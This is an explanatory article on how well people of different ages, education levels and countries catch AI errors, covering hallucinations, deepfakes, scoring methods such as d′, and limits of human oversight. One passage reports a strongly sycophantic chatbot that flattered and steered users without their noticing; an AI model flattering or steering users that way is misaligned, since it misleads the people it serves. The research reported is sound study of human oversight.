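# Who catches AI errors: differences by age, education and country, and whether they put society at risk

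## What counts as detecting an AI error, and how is the ability measured?

An AI error is a false statement, a bad recommendation or an unsafe action that comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as one that answers questions, writes news stories, advises doctors or produces lifelike pictures and voices. Many errors come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text to answer in ordinary language. LLMs can state invented details, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Other falsehoods are deliberate. AI-made misinformation is false content that someone produces with AI and presents as true, regardless of who spreads it. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that it passes for real.

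Someone often sees AI output before it does any harm, and whether harm follows depends partly on whether that person notices the problem. Researchers have looked for differences in this ability by age, education and country, and their work has raised two worries. One is that the harm from AI errors will be concentrated in the groups that miss the most errors. The other is that distributed oversight, the checking of AI by many separate people such as users, professionals, paid raters and journalists, may be weaker than it looks if many of them cannot spot errors. Assessing either worry requires deciding what counts as spotting an error and how to score it, and researchers disagree about both.

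### Four abilities

Experiments on spotting AI errors measure at least four skills, and someone who scores well on one may not score well on the others.

The most common of these is noticing a wrong answer from a chatbot. The user wants to check a reservation or understand a symptom, and nobody has asked them whether the answer is true. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments of this kind and split the user's reaction into skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, which can fail even when a person tries) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). A user may doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject it without having found an error. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured skepticism, so claims about whether people notice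 errors are often inferred from what they finally did.

In tests of whether people can spot false claims made with AI, participants read a headline or health post written by an LLM and rate how true it is. Being asked to rate a claim puts people on guard, which seldom happens in daily life. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people rarely stopped to ask whether a statement was true unless something prompted them. Scores on these tests may therefore overstate how well people spot false claims in daily life.

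Telling AI-made media from real media means judging its origin. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do not do this reliably better than chance, though they do better with voices than with images, and better with images than with text. It also finds no sign that people are keeping up as the fakes improve. In some experiments, however, people do beat chance. Participants in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) did so when picking out AI replies from human ones, by margins that differed markedly between generations of LLM. A detection score therefore depends on both the person and the model tested, and it goes out of date as models change.

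Resisting a persuasive chatbot is a separate ability, because a chatbot can persuade people without saying anything false. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation. A changed opinion does not prove that the person made an error, since they may have heard a good argument. But people can also fail to notice that a chatbot is steering them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a strongly sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its user, with a milder version. Many participants noticed that the answers differed but attributed this to how they had asked their questions. Neither experience with LLMs nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed the sycophancy.

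### AI-made does not mean false

The second and third abilities are the easiest to confuse, since news coverage of "AI fakes" treats them as one. People and machines can both write true or false reports, so someone who correctly identified every machine-written text would not know from that alone which texts were true.

In a few studies, the same people judge both whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is true. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants read news fragments and moved one slider from "machine" to "human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". Their judgements of origin were near chance. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants were better at judging whether AI-written news was true, the more important question, than whether a machine wrote it. When the text was true, they got its origin right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and its truth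 right 65.8% of the time. When the text was fake, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

The 14-point gap in origin judgements is curious because AI wrote both sets of texts. People may take an implausible story as a sign of AI, or the fake texts may have read differently. By contrast, *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that recognising a text as AI-written made no difference to how credible people found it, which suggests that the two judgements are independent. Either way, training people to recognise AI's style is a doubtful way to protect them from falsehood.

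### Following advice and rejecting it

Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot answer or other AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person identifies as wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found no agreed method for counting these across 22 experiments. Ten looked only at the final decision and counted over-reliance whenever the AI and the person were both wrong. But the person may have held the same wrong belief beforehand, in which case the AI changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Another ten experiments therefore asked for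 an unaided decision first, then showed the advice, and counted only the cases of disagreement. This isolates reliance better but is less like ordinary use, since few people write down their own answer before they open a chatbot. The remaining two scored whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

How much people say they trust AI is not a substitute for measuring how well they detect its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and participants could search the web. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, so trust made no detectable difference to accuracy over all six questions. In the statistical model, people differed clearly within each half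 of the questions but essentially not at all in total accuracy. Much of the variation between people therefore seems to have been in their willingness to accept the chatbot's answer. Familiarity with AI terms and tools was a partial exception, since it helped when the chatbot was wrong and did no significant harm when it was right. Six questions per person are a weak basis for ranking individuals, but the result suggests that comparing groups only on wrong answers could confuse a general reluctance to accept chatbot answers with an ability to detect errors.

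### Sensitivity and response bias

Two people can get the same number of answers right when one believes everything and the other disbelieves everything (*News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, 2026). The standard solution is to use signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that treats every judgement as an attempt to pick out a signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells true from false, from response bias, which is the person's general tendency to believe or doubt. Sensitivity is written d′ and pronounced "d prime".

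For someone who flags AI answers as wrong, the formula is

d′ = z(share of wrong items flagged) − z(share of right items flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into +1 and about 16% into −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 95% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 54%. A d′ of 0 means a person flags right and wrong answers equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

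An invented example shows why this matters. Of 100 chatbot answers, 20 are wrong. Two people check them all.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 6 (30%) | 11 (55%) |
| Right answers flagged (of 80) | 4 (5%) | 24 (30%) |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 82 | 67 |
| d′ | about 1.12 | about 0.65 |

A's d′ is z(30%) − z(5%), or −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. B's is z(55%) − z(30%), or 0.13 − (−0.52) = 0.65. B catches nearly twice as many errors as A but is worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. B finds five more errors because B is readier to flag any answer, and so also rejects twenty more correct answers. If A flagged 30% of the right answers, as B does, and kept the same d′, A would catch about 72% of the wrong ones, compared with B's 55%.

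B is still the safer checker if missing an error does far more harm than checking needlessly, as it may with a drug dose. The number of correct judgements is also a misleading measure, because someone who never flagged anything would score 80 out of 100 here, only two fewer than A, without catching any errors.

*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the published plan for a large reanalysis, measures response bias with c, which is minus one half of the sum of the two z values. With flagging as the response, A's c is about 1.08 and B's about 0.20, so both lean towards accepting answers, A much more strongly. The sign flips in studies that count "this is true" as the response. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the usual correction,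 which adds a half to the number of flags and one to the number of items. In a test with three wrong answers, a person who flags all three then gets 87.5%, the maximum, so short tests make it harder to tell the best performers apart.

People in real studies can behave much like Person B. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements on skin cancer, deepfakes, headlines and other tasks. People stuck to their own first judgement 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and 66% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, so the 80% mostly reflects stubbornness rather than an ability to detect AI errors.

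### Ratings and confidence

Research on misinformation more often uses discernment, the gap between how accurate a person rates true items and false ones. The largest summary, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found a gap of d = 1.12. This d, without the prime, is a standardised effect, meaning a difference divided by the spread of scores. It can also compare groups of people, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Participants also leaned towards doubt, as they were better at rating false news as false than true news as true.

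Discernment scores can mislead when used to compare groups, because they depend partly on how people use the rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled raters who separate true from false equally well but use a scale from 1 to 7 differently. The gap between average ratings of true and false items was 1.0 points for a rater who spread answers over the whole scale and 2.2 for one who mostly gave 1s and 7s. If one age group or country favours the ends of the scale, it will therefore look more discerning even if it is no better at telling true from false. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one and hardly changed in the same exercise.

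Even with a good measure, the results depend on the choice of items. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) consider not only sensitivity and the general threshold for belief but also myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever suits one's own views. If a test's false items happen to suit one group's views, that group will look gullible.

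Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of fifty judgements and gets forty-five of them right is well calibrated. Calibration can matter more than accuracy, because a person who knows they cannot tell whether an answer is right may check it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether immediate feedback would correct people's confidence as well as their answers. They had 254 Czech speakers pick the human-written text from pairs and recorded how confident they were.

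### The risk claim as a chain

These measures make it possible to test whether differences in catching AI errors put society at risk. The worry is justified only if four things are true. Groups must differ in their ability to detect AI errors. Those differences must be large compared with the rate at which everyone misses errors. The groups that are worst at catching errors must also encounter many of them in situations where errors can do serious harm. And shared checks must fail to make up for what individuals miss.

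If old and young people, or more and less educated people, have the same d′ on tests that mix right and wrong items, they do not differ in their ability to detect errors. A difference in catch rates alone doesn't show a difference in ability, because one group may catch more errors by being more suspicious of every item. That could still hurt the more trusting group, but it would call for a different remedy. AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to judge their output, also has to be tested, because people's ratings of their own literacy often disagree with their results. In the neighbouring field of media literacy, *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) finds that tested skill predicts discernment better than self-description does. People can also miss errors because of their working conditions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces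 and too little time among the reasons why overseers overlook warning signs. There is little direct evidence, and Blanchard and colleagues describe work on stable individual differences as limited.

A gap between groups can be statistically beyond doubt and still be small compared with the share of errors that both groups miss. Suppose one group misses 70% of errors and another misses 60%. Raising the weaker group to the level of the stronger would remove only a seventh of its misses. Findings like that would refute the claim that uneven ability is the main problem, because the larger problem would be a weakness that everyone shares.

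A group that is worse at detecting errors can still accept fewer of them if it encounters fewer. For example, a group that encounters ten errors a month and misses 70% of them accepts seven, while a group that encounters twenty and misses half accepts ten. If the people who score worst on detection tests turn out to use AI little, or mostly for trivial things, the harm will not be concentrated among them.

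Shared checks are the hardest part to test because their value depends on whether people miss the same errors. Five people like Person A, judging independently, would between them flag 83% of wrong answers, along with 23% of right ones. If the same fluent falsehoods fool all five, they do no better than one person would. Berger and colleagues tested a version in which a person and an AI judged separately and a second person settled disagreements. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But when the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time.

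## How often do people miss AI errors, whoever they are?

In most experiments, people overall miss AI errors at a high rate, which is the baseline for judging any gap between groups. The rate varies with what people are checking, whether they suspect a problem and which AI system produced the material.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

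In one of the first two experiments, people without the LLM declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it 3% of the time. In the other, people without it declined 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. The later experiments also measured accuracy, and some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 4, the LLM's answer appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

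| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have given up right answers that they knew or could have worked out, because the number of right answers would have stayed the same if people had only filled gaps in their knowledge with bad guesses.

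Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 30 and got 28% right, while those with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right. In the "cognitive surrender" experiments, a chatbot's errors also made people less accurate and more confident. Those experiments did not measure how often people declined to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used advice that was almost always wrong, because people who stop saying "I don't know" when they have a reliable chatbot may simply be making good use of it. The experiments therefore measure how vulnerable people are when a chatbot is wrong. They don't measure everyday harm, which also depends on how often chatbots are wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three were often right.

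As a rough calculation, suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time when the chatbot is right and 9% of the time when it is wrong. The chatbot would then need to be right on only about 23% of questions for people to beat the 27.5% they scored alone.

The film questions also gave people few clues that an answer was wrong. A sentence that gets a turtle's colour wrong shows no sign of the error, and someone who has never seen the film can't check it from memory. People's mistake was not admitting that they didn't know.

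### Professionals miss errors too

Film trivia is outside most people's expertise, so professionals might do better in their own work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, along with a list showing which of the five answers were right. The mark was too harsh in about half of the cases, where the work deserved 8, and too generous in the rest, where it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

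When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.38. When the mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference, and the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI.

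For judging how often people in general miss errors, the size of all four gaps matters more than the label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers could have found the fair one by counting the right answers. On average, their final marks were still off by 46% to 64% of those three points. Some teachers may have given credit for effort or partial understanding, so not every gap is an oversight. But they had much more help than a teacher would normally have when checking an AI's marking.

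Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness from an AI as a sign of competence. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one whether the mark was harsh or generous, and they gave those ratings only after marking. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees. But the estimates for different groups overlap, so this is weak evidence about who defers most.

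The errors in the experiment resemble real ones. A team led by the University of Cambridge had the April 2026 versions of three leading AI systems grade more than 750 psychology essays. The systems tended to grade the best essays too low and the worst too high. They chose the same broad grade band as the human examiners only 35% to 65% of the time.

DHInsights, a digital health publication, reported on experiments in which doctors seemed no better at noticing an AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study. The AI had classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment, and the doctors misjudged how well the treatment worked for them, even when patients healed just as often without it.

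Professionals can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better when they saw them. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can tell when the AI is right.

### AI-made text, images and video

Most experiments on AI-made media test whether people recognise its origin, not whether they believe false claims.

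Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found almost the same accuracy when people tried to tell real content from fake, but they disagree on whether people do better than chance. *As good as chance* combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found in searches during 2024. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. It was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The paper concludes that people do not beat chance, because the margin of error for overall accuracy, from 49% to 62%, includes 50%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of faces with 13,197 participants. It found an accuracy of 56.1% and concludes that people do beat chance. In both analyses, people got nearly half of the items wrong.

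Accuracy in individual experiments differs widely from that average. Among the 30 studies in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, accuracy was 28% for 20 language instructors trying to recognise machine translations, and 97% and 99% for two people assessing application statements. Seventeen of the studies concluded that people did no better than chance, but 12 of the 30 had fewer than 25 raters, too few to detect a modest skill. For texts that people use to judge someone's competence, such as application statements and academic papers, average accuracy was 58%.

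*Can Humans Tell?* is weaker evidence on text than its sample of 1,054 participants would suggest. About 98% of its news fragments were machine-written, which left few human-written ones for comparison, and its LLMs were no newer than GPT-4o. Its counts are also inconsistent, since it reports 2,318 judgements in total but at least five per participant, which would require more than 5,000. It found that accuracy declined after about 30 items, but the inconsistency makes it unclear how many people that finding is based on.

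Recent experiments with images and video give very different results. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on portraits, using the most realistic of several attempts by the image generator Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people real clips and clips made by three AI methods. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people on deepfake videos. The table's last column gives the sensitivity (d′) calculated from each experiment's overall rates.

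| Experiment | AI-made items called AI-made | Real items called AI-made | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão, portraits | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, video | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |

Much of the variation in detection rates probably comes from differences between the fakes. Pavão deliberately chose the hardest images, although people who post fakes online also tend to choose their best ones. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants recognised 79% of the clips that AI had made from a still image but only 43% of those made from a written description. Even the people who were best at telling fake videos from real ones, as measured by d′, missed 28% of the deepfakes. They were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so their confidence didn't help them spot the fakes.

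When average accuracy is this low, groups have little room to differ. If average accuracy is 54% and half the participants are guessing, the other half can average only 58%. *Is this real?* found accuracy near chance on deepfake images, and neither internet skills nor cognitive and socioemotional measures explained who did better. Some people do seem to have a skill, though. In a study of 250 adults included in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, certain people were consistently better at recognising AI-made faces. That skill may be narrow. In Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues' *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), participants beat chance with both faces and voices, but there was no sign of a general ability covering both.

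### Why errors get through

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may take an LLM's smooth writing as a sign of truth, as one explanation of their results. But they did not vary the wording of the advice, so people may equally have trusted the AI for other reasons, or found it convenient to have something to enter.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that supports this more directly. People looking up information reacted more to inconsistency in an LLM's responses than to incorrectness. If so, a wrong but consistent answer lacks the cue that people rely on most. A web search may turn up two pages that disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

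Checking also takes effort. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image. Their quick judgements were close to random. Slower ones were more accurate, and right answers began to outnumber wrong ones at around 15 seconds. People who looked for longer may have been more interested or more able, so this doesn't prove that extra time would help everyone.

The film experiments are better evidence that effort matters, because the researchers randomly chose who would be paid. Payment raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, although the advice stayed the same. When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, those who were paid asked slightly less often (in experiment 2, on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants). So some of the failure comes from people not being willing to make the effort, but paid participants with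 AI still did much worse than those without it.

People are less likely to check when they have no reason to expect a problem. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* also covers a small experiment with 21 women. Participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't told.

A good record can have a similar effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

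People bid less when the tool made more errors, but only slightly. Someone who cared only about expected winnings, and who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents as errors increased, a fall of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. They were furthest below the tool's apparent value when it had made the fewest errors. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. Errors on easy diagrams, which a person would seldom get wrong, did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

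Anthis and colleagues made every error visible. In ordinary use, errors that people miss can't reduce their trust, so they may keep thinking a tool is more reliable than it is.

Older research on automation, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people scrutinise a machine less as they come to trust it. If so, people should miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The film experiments can't confirm this because their chatbot was almost always wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when a chatbot is usually right.

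### Are the remaining errors harder to spot?

The newer LLMs' answers to the film questions suggest what errors look like as models improve. All three failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 answered that she drives a scooter, and Gemini that she has no car of her own. Claude named a Toyota Auris and cited an online database of cars in films.

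Claude's answer gives the right make but the wrong model and cites a source, so few people would question it. But anyone who asked all three LLMs would have noticed that they disagreed. Participants never saw these answers, so the experiments don't show whether people would catch fewer errors of this kind.

Images from newer AI generators are not always harder to detect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), 524 people judged faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Their accuracy depended strongly on the generator but did not consistently fall for more recent ones. One reason may be that a new generator can remove old flaws but introduce new ones. Malformed teeth were fairly common in images from the older StyleGAN3 and absent from those made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, but more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces had unnaturally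 smooth skin. The generator also mattered in one study in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, where people recognised 64% of AI-made images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

If a chatbot makes fewer errors, people may accept fewer in total, even if the remaining ones are harder to spot. Suppose its error rate falls from 20 to 5 in every 100 answers, while the share of errors that people miss rises from 60% to 90%. They would then accept 4.5 errors per 100 answers instead of 12. Harm could still increase if they asked more than about 2.7 times as many questions, or began to trust the chatbot with decisions where a single error could have serious consequences.

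## Are the old or the young more easily misled by AI?

Which group is more easily misled depends on what people are judging. In the largest experiments, older adults are better than young adults at telling real headlines from AI-written fakes, but much worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones. The two groups do about equally well with scam emails.

### Headlines

Much of the evidence on headlines comes from the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which shows people 20 headlines and asks whether each is real or fake. Ten are real headlines from accurate, politically neutral outlets, and the other ten are fakes generated by AI. Someone who doubts every headline gets only ten right, so a high score requires telling real headlines from fake ones.

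In *Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, published in *Personality and Individual Differences* in 2025, Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo and colleagues analysed the results of 66,242 people in 24 countries. According to ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*, Generation Z (born 1997 to 2012) judged an average of 16.42 headlines correctly, compared with 17.58 for Millennials, 17.86 for Generation X and 17.84 for Baby Boomers.

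Generation Z therefore made about 3.6 mistakes in 20 headlines and Generation X about 2.1. That is two-thirds more mistakes, but a difference of less than one and a half headlines. The researchers concede that their effects "may not seem large at first glance" but argue that small differences matter because people see so much misinformation online. That is reasonable if the gap persists during ordinary scrolling, but the test doesn't measure that, and people are on guard when they take a test. Unfinished education may also explain part of the gap. Nobody in Generation Z was older than 27, and people of any age with no more than a high-school education averaged 16.35 correct answers.

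The sample is a bigger problem. Dolan (2025) explains in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* that people took the test on a public website, in English, after hearing about it from press releases, social media or friends. About 79% called themselves liberal and 7% conservative. They were also unusually good at the test. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* (University of Cambridge) describes a YouGov poll of 1,516 US adults, who got only about two-thirds of the headlines right, about three fewer than even the website's Generation Z visitors. But the poll found the same age pattern, as 11% of people aged 18 to 29 scored high, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. So the age gap doesn't come only from who visited the website, and it may be wider in the general population.

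In the University of Virginia's *Research Finds Gen Z, Millennials More Vulnerable to Fake News*, Hudson Golino, one of the test's designers, attributes older people's better results to the knowledge and skills that people build up over their lives, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence. Someone who has followed the news for forty years has more to compare a headline with. Heavy internet use may also make people worse at judging headlines. Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* reports that people in the YouGov poll who spent more time online had more trouble with the headlines. But a poll can't show which came first, and people who know less about the news may spend their time online on other things.

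The advantage of age may not last into very old age. A study from the University of Florida and the University of Central Florida, described in ScienceDaily's *Aging and fake news*, found that older adults were no more likely than young adults to fall for fake news, except for the "oldest old".

### AI-made faces, scenes and voices

Young people are less easily misled by AI-generated pictures than older people. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 to judge whether portraits were real or AI-generated. Each participant saw 20 portraits. Half were real photographs, and ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had generated the rest in July 2025. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later gave the results by age for almost the same participants. The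 table shows these results beside the headline scores, since both tests have 20 items.

| Test | Group | Correct | Mistakes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Generation Z | 82% | 3.6 |
| Headlines | Millennials | 88% | 2.4 |
| Headlines | Generation X | 89% | 2.1 |
| Headlines | Baby Boomers | 89% | 2.2 |
| Portraits | 20s | 88.5% | 2.3 |
| Portraits | 30s | 87.7% | 2.5 |
| Portraits | 40s | 80.5% | 3.9 |
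| Portraits | 50s | 71.8% | 5.6 |
| Portraits | 60s | 65.9% | 6.8 |

People in their 60s made three times as many mistakes with the portraits as people in their 20s, a difference of 4.5 portraits. That is about three times the largest gap between generations on headlines. Sensitivity (d′) fell with age, while response bias stayed close to zero. Older participants were therefore worse at telling the two kinds of portrait apart, not just more trusting.

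These participants also chose to take the test, which offered them a score and a playful title, and most found it in online communities or on social media. The older ones may have been more used to the internet than most people their age. If so, the true gap would be larger.

Among people using phones, the age gap was also wider for fakes that were harder to detect. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points per year of age on the ChatGPT-4o portraits, which were harder for everyone, and by 0.48 points on the Imagen 3 portraits. The gap would not keep widening as fakes improved, because it would disappear if nobody could detect them.

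The device people use also seems to matter. Overall accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, a difference of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers between people forty years apart in age. Close-up eyesight commonly weakens from the forties onwards, which could reduce accuracy most on small screens, but Kim and Kim did not measure eyesight. People also chose their own device, and few older participants used a computer, so phone and computer users may have differed in other ways.

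Most studies of other AI-made media also suggest that older people are more easily misled. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested 104 German-speaking adults on landscapes, buildings and interiors, and found that the odds of recognising an AI-made scene fell with age. They also cite a study of 260 people that found no significant difference between age groups. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large game-based experiment from 2022 in which deepfake recordings fooled older players more often. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no consistent link with age for deepfake videos. But the reviewed studies were not designed to compare age groups, and some had few older participants.

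Washburn and colleagues showed faces to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 as they lay in a brain scanner. Participants saw each face for three seconds, then rated how real it looked. Both groups rated the deepfakes as more real than the real photographs, and the difference was larger in the older group. The researchers had removed fakes with obvious flaws, which helps explain why people did so much worse here than in the portrait study.

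The older group had almost two more years of education than the younger group and scored higher on crystallised intelligence, but far lower on fluid intelligence, which covers quick reasoning with unfamiliar material. Their accumulated knowledge evidently didn't help them here, even if Golino is right that such knowledge helps people judge headlines. That makes sense, because knowing a lot about the world doesn't help someone tell whether a stranger's face is real.

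How people check images may also affect how easily they are misled. *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* tested people on altered photographs, not specifically AI-made ones, and found that older adults were worse at noticing and locating the changes. They were more likely than others to say that they checked for inconsistent shadows and lighting, which was not associated with better detection, and less likely to use methods that were. Better advice might narrow that part of the gap.

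### Scam emails

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) gave 106 students (average age 20) and 108 older adults (average age 70) two sets of 24 emails. Half of each set were scams, and some participants received training between the sets. The researchers did not choose the emails for being AI-written, so the experiment tests general skill at spotting fraud.

Across both sets, young adults caught 74% of the scams and older adults 73%. Young adults recognised 60% of the genuine emails and older adults 55%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Sensitivity, calculated for each person, did not differ reliably between the age groups, and neither did response bias. The results were about seven times more likely if age made no difference to sensitivity than if it did.

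Older adults rated their certainty at 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the students, but were no more accurate. Their extra confidence could make them less likely to check. Older people are not overconfident about everything, however. In the portrait study, confidence and accuracy both fell with age. In the headline study, Generation Z had the lowest scores, but Dolan reports that their estimates of their own ability correlated most strongly with their scores.

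The older adults in the email experiment came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. They are probably more used to the internet than most 70-year-olds, so the result doesn't show that older people in general are as good as students at spotting scams.

### Why do older people share more false news?

Studies have repeatedly found that older adults share more misinformation than younger adults, especially on Facebook. If people share false news because they can't recognise it, this finding is hard to reconcile with older adults' good scores on headline tests.

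Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested whether older people are worse at judging news or more partisan. They studied 697 people in Brazil around the 2022 presidential election and 1,716 in the United States around that year's midterm elections. Age did not robustly predict how well people separated true from false news, either when judging its accuracy or when saying what they would share. But older people were more willing to believe and share news that favoured their own side, and differences in income and education did not explain this.

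A partisan reader can do well on a balanced test and still believe a lot of false news. If half of a test's false headlines favour a reader's own party and half favour the other, someone who believes 40% of both kinds will believe as many overall as a more partisan reader who believes 60% of those favouring their own side and 20% of the others. But if 90% of the false stories in both readers' social media feeds favour their own side, the first reader will still believe 40% of them, while the second will believe 56%. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test would miss much of this difference, because its real headlines come from politically neutral outlets and none of its scores separates headlines that favour a reader's own side from those that don't.

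Poor digital skills and cognitive decline are less convincing explanations for why people share political news as they do. Either should make people worse at telling true stories from false ones, whichever side a story favours, but Ramos and Van Boven found no robust evidence of that. Differences in people's tendency to reflect before answering, enjoyment of thinking and faith in intuition did not explain the effect of age on partisan sharing either. But those are measures of thinking style, not memory or mental speed, so they don't rule out cognitive decline as an explanation among the very old.

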